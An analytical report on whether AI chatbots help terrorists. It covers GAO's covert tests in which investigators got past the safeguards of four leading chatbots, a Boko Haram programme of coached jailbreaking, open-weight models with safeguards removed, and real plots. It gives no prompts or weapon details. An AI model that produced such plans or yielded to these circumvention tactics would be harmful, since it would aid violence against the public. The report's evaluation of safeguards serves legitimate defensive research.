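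Compliance depended heavily on how the testers worded a request. With the technical content unchanged, it was 17 percent for one wording and 42 percent for another. Two careful organisations could therefore test the same model and publish very different refusal rates. Refusals also varied greatly by subject.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it asked single questions, only in English, about 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had listed. That is fair for how often models comply, since a persistent user would get more out of them. But the one-third figure may not be a floor for real help, because nobody tried to use the answers, and a plotter who could not act on them would have gained nothing. The organisation also has some interest in showing that existing tests miss a lot, since it hopes developers will build its list of misuses into their own tests.

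### The government's covert tests

Neither of these studies needed a jailbreak, but GAO investigators did in covert tests whose results the agency released in November 2026. In spring 2026 they tested the four most-used AI platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two platforms, chosen at random, got a scenario for causing mass casualties, and the other two got one for causing economic harm. In less than 12 hours, each platform produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

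In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes the method more fully. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, but they then got past the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common and has not published. They had planned to stop testing a platform after 24 working hours if it had produced nothing feasible, but each platform produced something feasible in less than half that time.

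ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) points out that GAO's investigators tested each platform only once. They succeeded in all four attempts, but even if their true chance of success were only one in two, they would have done so in about one run out of 16. The result shows that people with moderate persistence could get past these safeguards, but not how reliably they could do it or which platform was weakest. GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

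#### What the experts verified

The investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an industry association. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), these experts confirmed that the devices would have worked and that the economic attack would have had an effect. The investigators also visited suggested sites, found suggested materials on sale, and looked into whether buying them would be reported to the authorities. They did not build any of the devices, and Brinsa notes that they could not check every step.

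GAO called a plan "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". Of the stages in the model, the experts checked much of the know-how and part of the access to materials. They could not check whether the plotter would have avoided discovery or gone through with the attack. ABC News reports that GAO considered one platform's advice on escaping attention potentially useful to an attacker, but nobody could safely test whether it would work against the police.

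The plans also contained errors. According to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, one plan put roads in the wrong place, and a visit to the site in another showed high walls that would have made the target hard to see. These errors were not serious enough to change GAO's verdict, and a plotter who visited the sites could have noticed them too, but they fit Kenney's point about local knowledge.

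#### The missing comparison

GAO accepts that the information was not new, but claims that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. The method it describes included no testers who used only the internet, so "weeks or months" is a judgement rather than a measurement. That judgement may well be right, but an investigator with a search engine might have produced a workable plan in a few days, in which case the platforms saved much less time.

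The testers were also trained investigators, despite their personas. They knew what a usable plan should contain and could tell when an answer fell short. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A novice might have taken longer or settled for a useless answer.

Mascaro reports that Maggie Hassan, the senator who asked for the tests, responded that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and promised hearings in January. The tests show that the platforms would produce such plans for someone determined, but they provide much less evidence about how many more attacks would succeed as a result.

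### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Companies replace their models every few months, so these replies are reasonable, but only repeating the tests could show whether the newer safeguards work better.

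Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. It said it could not verify GAO's findings, and FedScoop reports that the company also objected to the comparison between models. Anthropic says it uses several layers of protection because it assumes that people can defeat any single one.

How much layers of safeguards help depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three layers stops 80 percent of attempts and their failures are independent, fewer than 1 percent of attempts get through all three. If the same attempts defeat every layer, 20 percent get through, as many as with one layer. The results suggest that failures on at least some platforms were not independent, or that the testers made enough attempts to get through anyway.

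OpenAI, which gave the most specific reply, reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. Company representatives told GAO that, in what seems to be the same set of conversations, about a third of the responses were benign, a third were refusals, and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, responded in an interview that the testers had still got the information they wanted.

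Both sides could be right about the same conversations, because a refusal rate that sounds excellent for one question can offer little protection against someone who asks all day. Three lapses in 325 responses is a rate of just under 1 percent. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of being a lapse, someone who sent 325 messages would have a 96 percent chance of getting at least one. If the company cut the rate to a tenth of that, the chance would still be 28 percent. Real messages are not independent, however, and a single lapse would not amount to an attack plan.

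| Test | Would the chatbot have refused? | Beyond what is easy to find? | Correct? | Can the user act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Measured; most chatbots helped when asked | Not part of the score | Not part of the score | Not tested |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Measured; 57% full refusals | Graded against web searches | Considered for the most dangerous weapons | Not tested |
| GAO | Yes; all four platforms refused at first | No comparison; GAO says the information was not new | Partly, by experts and site visits | Judged likely, but nobody carried out the plans |

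A trial with three groups could test all four conditions at once. Each group would attempt a harmless practical task. The first would have only the internet, the second a chatbot with its safeguards on, and the third the same chatbot without them. The difference in results between the first and third groups would measure what the chatbot can add, and the difference between the second and third would measure what a jailbreak can add.

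### Open-weight models as the baseline

The comparison with a web search leaves out open-weight models, which a plotter who could not jailbreak a chatbot could use instead of a search engine. People have removed the safeguards from some of these models, including the two that Tech Against Terrorism tested, and published the modified versions. If an unguarded model is freely available, jailbreaking a guarded one helps a plotter only to the extent that the guarded model is more capable.

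As an invented example, suppose a plotter's chance of acquiring a piece of know-how is 40 percent with a search engine, 52 percent with a free unguarded model, and 55 percent with a jailbroken chatbot from a leading company. The jailbroken chatbot would add 15 percentage points over the search engine and three over the free model.

For most conventional attacks, the best models probably have little advantage over ordinary ones, because the knowledge involved is old and widely published. The advantage may be larger for difficult biology, where accuracy matters more and newer models make fewer mistakes. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated a large new open-weight model on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American systems reached between step 28 and step 29. These figures shouldn't be applied to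 physical weapons, but they show that freely available models are still not as good as the best ones.

As open-weight models improve, jailbreaking any given chatbot gives less of an advantage, but that doesn't make chatbots in general less of a concern. In the invented example, if the free model improved until it also gave the plotter a 55 percent chance, a jailbreak would add nothing because the same help would be available without one. The plotter would still be 15 points better off than with a search engine.

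Many plotters who already have a popular chatbot on their phone would not look for a modified model, even if one were available. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home, although somebody else can host them. Removing the safeguards can also make a model worse at other things. For a plotter who knows nothing about modified models, the search engine may still be the right baseline.

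A safeguard on one company's chatbot therefore protects less if people can easily get and use unguarded models of similar ability. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track the distribution of open models without safeguards, but not to ban open models. It also wants developers to test models for terrorist misuse before release.

### What imperfect safeguards are still worth

GAO's investigators were paid to keep trying after the first refusals. Some people with a vague idea of violence would have stopped there, and since the prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, they might have gotten nothing. Nobody knows how many people would give up this early. Those who are curious, angry or undecided are the most likely to, and someone who has already spent months on a plot is the least likely.

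If safeguards add a day to planning that would otherwise take an afternoon, they barely change a plot that lasts around nine months. The delay helps only if it leads the planners to give up or gives someone time to notice them.

Refusals can help a company notice someone planning an attack. If OpenAI's breakdown is right, about 200 of the messages in its test led to a refusal or a redirection, and each gave the company a chance to see that something was wrong. A plotter who eventually gets past the safeguards may have left a long record of attempts for reviewers to find.

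After the tests ended, one company suspended the covert account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, though Brinsa notes that GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Brinsa objects that the plan was already out by then, which is a fair criticism of a safeguard meant to keep information from the user. But a real plotter would still have had most of the preparation left to do, so a warning to the police at that point could have come in time. Suspending the account without warning the police would mostly have alerted the plotter that someone had noticed.

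Suspensions can also limit the number of attempts. In the example with a 1 percent chance of a lapse, a user whose account lasted 50 messages instead of 325 would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one lapse, rather than 96 percent. Suspension doesn't have this effect if the user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. It also requires the company to judge the whole conversation rather than each message alone. Walsh says current technology can't work out the motive behind a question. He is probably right about a single question, since a novelist and a plotter may type the same words, but their behaviour is more likely to differ over hundreds of messages.

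Safeguards may also deter people from asking, if they believe somebody might read the conversation. Nobody has measured this effect, and some of those deterred would use an unguarded model instead. The effect depends on what plotters believe about the safeguards, which may have little to do with how well the safeguards work. Plotters are probably less deterred after news that investigators got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, and more deterred after news of an arrest that began with a company's report.

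## What attackers and armed groups have done with chatbots

By late 2026 there were enough real cases to compare with the trials and safeguard tests. The records usually show roughly what a plotter used a chatbot for, and sometimes whether it refused, but almost never what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026, ICCT published an analysis of twelve violent plots in Europe and North America. It covers operational use of AI, meaning help with preparing or carrying out an attack, and leaves out the many militants who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. ICCT had identified at least eleven such plots in the two regions since the start of 2025.

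Police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the "potential planning" of the attack, but they have released few details. The German broadcaster DW notes that security agencies often don't say how a suspect used AI. A plot can therefore count as a chatbot case before anyone outside the investigation knows whether the suspect asked about explosives or only for everyday information such as bus times.

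All twelve plots in the analysis involved a chatbot, so they cannot show how common chatbot use is among plotters. Europol counted 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in the EU in 2025 alone, so plots with known chatbot use appear to be a minority. The true share is probably higher, because investigators do not always look for chatbot use or disclose it.

The twelve cases also can't show whether plotters who use chatbots succeed more often than those who don't. That would take a comparison group of similar plots, and even then the comparison could mislead because it would leave out plots that people quietly abandoned. Investigators mostly learn about chatbot use by searching a suspect's devices or getting records from a company, which they can do only after they have a suspect.

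Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber of the publication Militant Wire keep a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025), which republished their findings, lists three uses of AI. Plotters used it to learn about subjects relevant to an attack, to create images of what they had in mind, and to refine their plans in conversation. The conversations are the most likely source of uplift. A search engine could have provided much of the learning, and an image doesn't make an attack easier to carry out, though creating one might strengthen the plotter's commitment.

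Suspects also ask chatbots for approval. DW quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chat logs in which suspects seek bomb-making instructions, ideological validation or a justification for an attack. Other requests in the records would not have helped anyone commit the crime. The man suspected of starting the fire that devastated Pacific Palisades in California in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette.

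### Attacks in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala and Delhi

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before explosives in the vehicle went off. Seven other people had minor injuries. The police said he had used ChatGPT in his preparations, and the sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using it to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity, which would mean he did not need a jailbreak.

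The chatbot probably made little difference to the outcome. Livelsberger had many years of military training and could have found the same information with a search engine. A federal explosives official said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that experience.

In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Bartkus, and injured four other people. According to a federal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, records from an AI chat program showed Bartkus researching explosives. Prosecutors accused Park of sending Bartkus material for the bomb, but Park died in custody before he could be tried. If the accusation was true, Bartkus still depended on another person for physical material, which no chatbot could supply.

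Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Press reports say he had spent months using ChatGPT to prepare and had used it to write a manifesto. According to the Associated Press report *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026), he allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups and wrote in it that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting".

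Better information probably did not determine whether the stabbing took place. Months of conversation with the chatbot might have affected the attacker's resolve, but we would need the chat logs to judge that. The chatbot's effect on resolve is also the main question in the Windsor Castle case. Help with the manifesto may have mattered more for the attention he wanted than for the attack itself.

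An EU document that Cook cites gives no political motive for the Pirkkala attack. Europol keeps no statistics on "nihilistic" violence of this kind, because definitions differ and some of it is ordinary crime. People compiling lists of terrorist plots may therefore disagree about whether to include Pirkkala. Only a dozen or so cases are known, so a few such decisions can noticeably change the total.

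The car explosion near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 was by far the deadliest of these attacks, killing more than a dozen people. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This finding does not establish the assistance claimed in the headline, because the cell may have learned nothing useful from ChatGPT.

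The Delhi suspects also had other sources of help. Several of the suspects were doctors, and Indian police had seized a large stock of explosive material from the network shortly before the explosion. Indian news outlets reported that contacts abroad had sent one member instructional videos. A group with these resources might well have built a bomb without a chatbot. The chatbot could still have saved them time or corrected a mistake, but only the conversations could show whether it did.

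Allen's article for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, adds a foiled plot in Singapore and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers. Together, these cases are good evidence that plotters now consult chatbots. The public evidence on the four attacks above does not show that any attacker was stuck on a problem until a chatbot solved it.

### The Cambridge study of Boko Haram

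The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from a study Juelich published in July 2026 with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. She did 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. The interviewees came from both main factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS. According to ADF Magazine, they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Juelich told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that people rarely talk about this subject and that almost a decade of work on the group had made the interviews possible.

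HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of the findings. Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions led by foreign jihadists between 2023 and 2025. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and helped afterwards. Former JAS members said they had been trained through different contacts.

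Both factions then set up specialist AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts each unit at five to 20 people. CounterVortex's blog post *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* adds that the factions chose trusted people already in senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers and engineers. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit, which sent back an answer.

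The interviewees described using chatbots before, during and after attacks, for help with weapons, planning, logistics and security, and to review what had gone wrong. Many of their questions were about everyday problems. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that the chatbots served as an "operational assistant", and that public discussion had focused too much on catastrophic weapons. Some interviewees were open to using such weapons, but the group's use of AI remained conventional.

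#### Whether the group needed jailbreaks

The group needed a jailbreak for only some of its requests, because some of the information was general enough that a chatbot would give it to anyone. The interviewees said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about explosives or attack planning. They described the refusals as manageable, because trained members could often get past them and outside trainers helped when members could not.

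ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". ICCT's statement that the study shows how easily terrorist groups can bypass "all guardrails" is therefore too strong. The users also needed coaching to get past the safeguards, and a lone plotter would usually have had no trainer to ask.

The testimony mostly concerns chatbots from 2023 and 2024. AI companies told the New York Times that their safeguards have improved significantly since then. ASIS International calls this debatable, and the GAO investigators' success in spring 2026 supports its doubts. But that success doesn't show whether the methods that worked for Boko Haram still work, and Juelich did not test them on newer models.

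#### Whether the group became more effective

The interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. According to HSToday's summary, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International nevertheless concludes that the accounts indicate uplift. That may well be right, but the study had no comparison that could establish it.

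### How far the testimony can be trusted

The 57 interviews came from only 27 people, some of whom may have heard the same stories in the same camps, so the accounts aren't all independent evidence. Juelich needed people who knew something about the subject and would talk to her, so she didn't select them at random from the group's membership. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate what share of the group's attacks involved AI.

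A commander would probably remember accurately whether foreigners came to his camp with laptops and taught a class. He would find it harder to know why a later attack went well, because the group's weapons, its opponents and the experience of its fighters were all changing at the same time. The trainers may also have passed on other knowledge, so an improvement after their visit would not necessarily be due to the chatbots.

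Commanders are also most likely to seek advice after something has gone wrong, which can make useless advice look good. Suppose every attack has a 50 percent chance of success whatever the group does. If commanders consult a chatbot after each failure, the next attack will still succeed half the time, and each success will look like an improvement that followed the advice.

Former members may have reasons to exaggerate. Some might want to impress a researcher, and others might prefer to credit a machine for a bomb they helped make. They could also have played down their own part or left things out.

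However, members of two rival factions described similar training and units. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported his own early findings. Without widespread chatbot use, the whole account would require a good deal of coincidence or coordination. The evidence that the groups used chatbots is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the results.

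Press accounts differ on when the interviews took place. The Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026, while Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Small Wars Journal may have given the dates of the events described in the interviews instead. Juelich told the AFP news agency, in an interview carried by eNCA as *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the testimony covers chatbot use in 2023 and 2024, and that one person could speak about 2025. Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) also describes use up to the middle of 2025.

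Chatbots improve quickly, so if advice from the models of 2023 and 2024 was useful to the group, advice from later models could be more useful, provided the group can still get it.

### Why an armed group can use advice that a novice cannot

The AI units drew on people who already built weapons or had engineering skills. Like trained scientists, such people are better than novices at asking the right question and recognising a bad answer. They also have materials and somewhere to work, so they can use good advice soon after they receive it.

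An armed group can also survive more failed attempts than a lone attacker. AFP's account describes fighters who had to practise repeatedly before a piece of advice worked, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some fighters died practising such advice. A group with hundreds of members can try again after these losses, but a lone attacker who makes the same mistake is dead or in hospital, and probably known to the police.

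A calculation with invented numbers shows how much repeated attempts matter. Suppose one in ten of an attacker's own ideas for solving a problem would work, and a chatbot raises this to one in five. If attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one idea that works is as follows:

| Attempts the attacker can make | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
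| 30 | 96% | 99.9% |

The person with one attempt doubles their chance of success but will still probably fail. A group with ten attempts gains more in percentage points, and once it finds a method that works, it can reuse it and teach it to other units. A group with 30 attempts would almost certainly have found a working method without the chatbot, which mainly saves it time and casualties by cutting the average number of attempts before the first success from ten to five.

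These numbers help clarify an apparent conflict between the Cambridge study and Hall, the British reviewer. Computer Weekly reports that Hall thinks any gains from generative AI "may be incremental rather than dramatic" and are likely to be more relevant to lone attackers than to organised groups. A lone attacker with no specialist to consult may indeed gain more from each good answer, but an organised group is better able to turn an answer into an attack, and it attacks far more often.

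The difference also affects which countermeasures are likely to work. In a separate report quoted by ADF Magazine, Steph Guerra of RAND argues that cutting off materials and information may disrupt a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group is harder to stop this way, and Guerra thinks raising the cost of an attack, or the chance of being caught, may do more to deter it. If the former members are right about their trainers, chatbot refusals alone would not have stopped Boko Haram, but they might still stop someone with no help.

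### Whether adoption has been slow and selective

Before the Cambridge study, many specialists expected terrorists to be cautious about AI. David Wells, a former UN counter-terrorism official, argued in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (2024) that forecasts should consider what affects how and when terrorists adopt a technology, not only what the technology can do. He was also concerned that AI's wider effects, such as job losses and unreliable information, could make radicalisation more likely. That would increase the number of people who try to mount attacks, even if none of them used a chatbot.

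In an article published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke discuss the Islamic State's use of AI. They reject the idea that a new technology by itself determines how terrorists will behave. They describe political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to conceal and available to any customer. Chatbots fit this description well, so the theory gives a reason to expect extremists to adopt them quickly, even if the effects turn out to be modest.

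Boko Haram adopted chatbots quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the interviewees date the first foreign training sessions to 2023, when few companies had trained their managers to use chatbots. Juelich told AFP that adoption had been much faster, more extensive and more systematic than researchers had thought, and the evidence supports her claim for this group.

We should be careful about applying this to other groups, because the study describes Boko Haram as one of the most adaptable armed groups, according to ASIS International. According to the study, similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its network. This inference is reasonable, especially as the trainers came from outside Nigeria, but the interviews cover only one movement.

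The evidence suggests that the group was selective more than slow in adopting chatbots. The leaders restricted them to trusted specialists and used them to improve things the group already did. In the New York Times article, analysts and officials say that terrorist organisations usually adopt technology "cautiously, selectively, and pragmatically", and most of that fits what the former members described. But the group restricted who could use the chatbots more than what they could ask. Juelich says her interviewees understood that they could use AI for any kind of question.

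The sceptical view has also changed as evidence has accumulated. The December 2025 Militant Wire analysis, which Broekaert co-wrote, found "a notable rise" that year in incidents where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks, as quoted by DW. This finding is consistent with the expectation that adoption would depend on circumstances.

European security services regard the terrorist threat as persistent rather than fundamentally changed, according to *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 41 official reports from 23 EU member states. Most of the reports came out in 2025, though, so they would have missed much of the recent evidence. National threat levels are also too broad to show a small improvement in what plotters can do.

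The 2026 evidence shows that Boko Haram, at least, does not use AI mainly for propaganda. The effects may still be modest, because a group can adopt a tool quickly and gain only a little from it, as many businesses have found. Subrahmanian expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with groups relying mostly on commercial and openly available tools.

### Why use is not proof of uplift

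The number of plots involving chatbots could rise even if chatbots were useless to plotters. Suppose that 20 percent of young people use chatbots for everyday questions one year and 60 percent do two years later. If plotters use chatbots at the same rates, the number of plots with a chatbot in the record will triple, even if there are no more plots than before and the plotters are no more capable. Earlier plotters would have left similar records in a search engine.

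The chatbot may also have replaced another source that would have worked just as well. If someone with a good manual asks a chatbot instead, the chat log may look alarming, but the uplift could be close to zero, or negative if the chatbot's advice is worse.

Plotters can also be wrong about how much a tool helps them. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) uses the term "false affordance" for a tool that seems to offer something it does not deliver. An attacker's enthusiasm for a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps. One of Juelich's interviewees said that trial and error can kill you, while AI gives you accuracy. He may have been right about some of the advice, but fighters died practising other advice.

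A false affordance is not always harmless, because misplaced confidence might lead a person to start who would otherwise have stayed at home.

The attackers may still have gotten some uplift, but it is hard to detect from public evidence because most of the conversations are secret and nobody can rerun an attack without the chatbot. A chat log could provide much stronger evidence if it showed that a plotter had failed at a task several times, received a specific correction, and then succeeded. Investigators would still need to check whether a search would have turned up the same correction.

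For Boko Haram, comparing commanders who were trained earlier with those trained later might give better evidence. Suppose the success rate rose from 50 to 60 percent in units whose commanders had attended a session, and from 50 to 56 percent over the same period in units whose commanders had not. The training would then seem to account for about four of the ten percentage points, and other changes for the rest. The estimate could be too high if the group picked its best commanders for training, or too low if the AI units also sent advice to untrained commanders.

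Several groups hold the information for such a comparison. Company logs could show what a unit asked and when, and military records could show how its attacks went before and afterwards. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies can see suspicious use, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers have interviews like Juelich's. She said this kind of research is "not perfect" alone but could be very valuable combined with other information. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share what they know.
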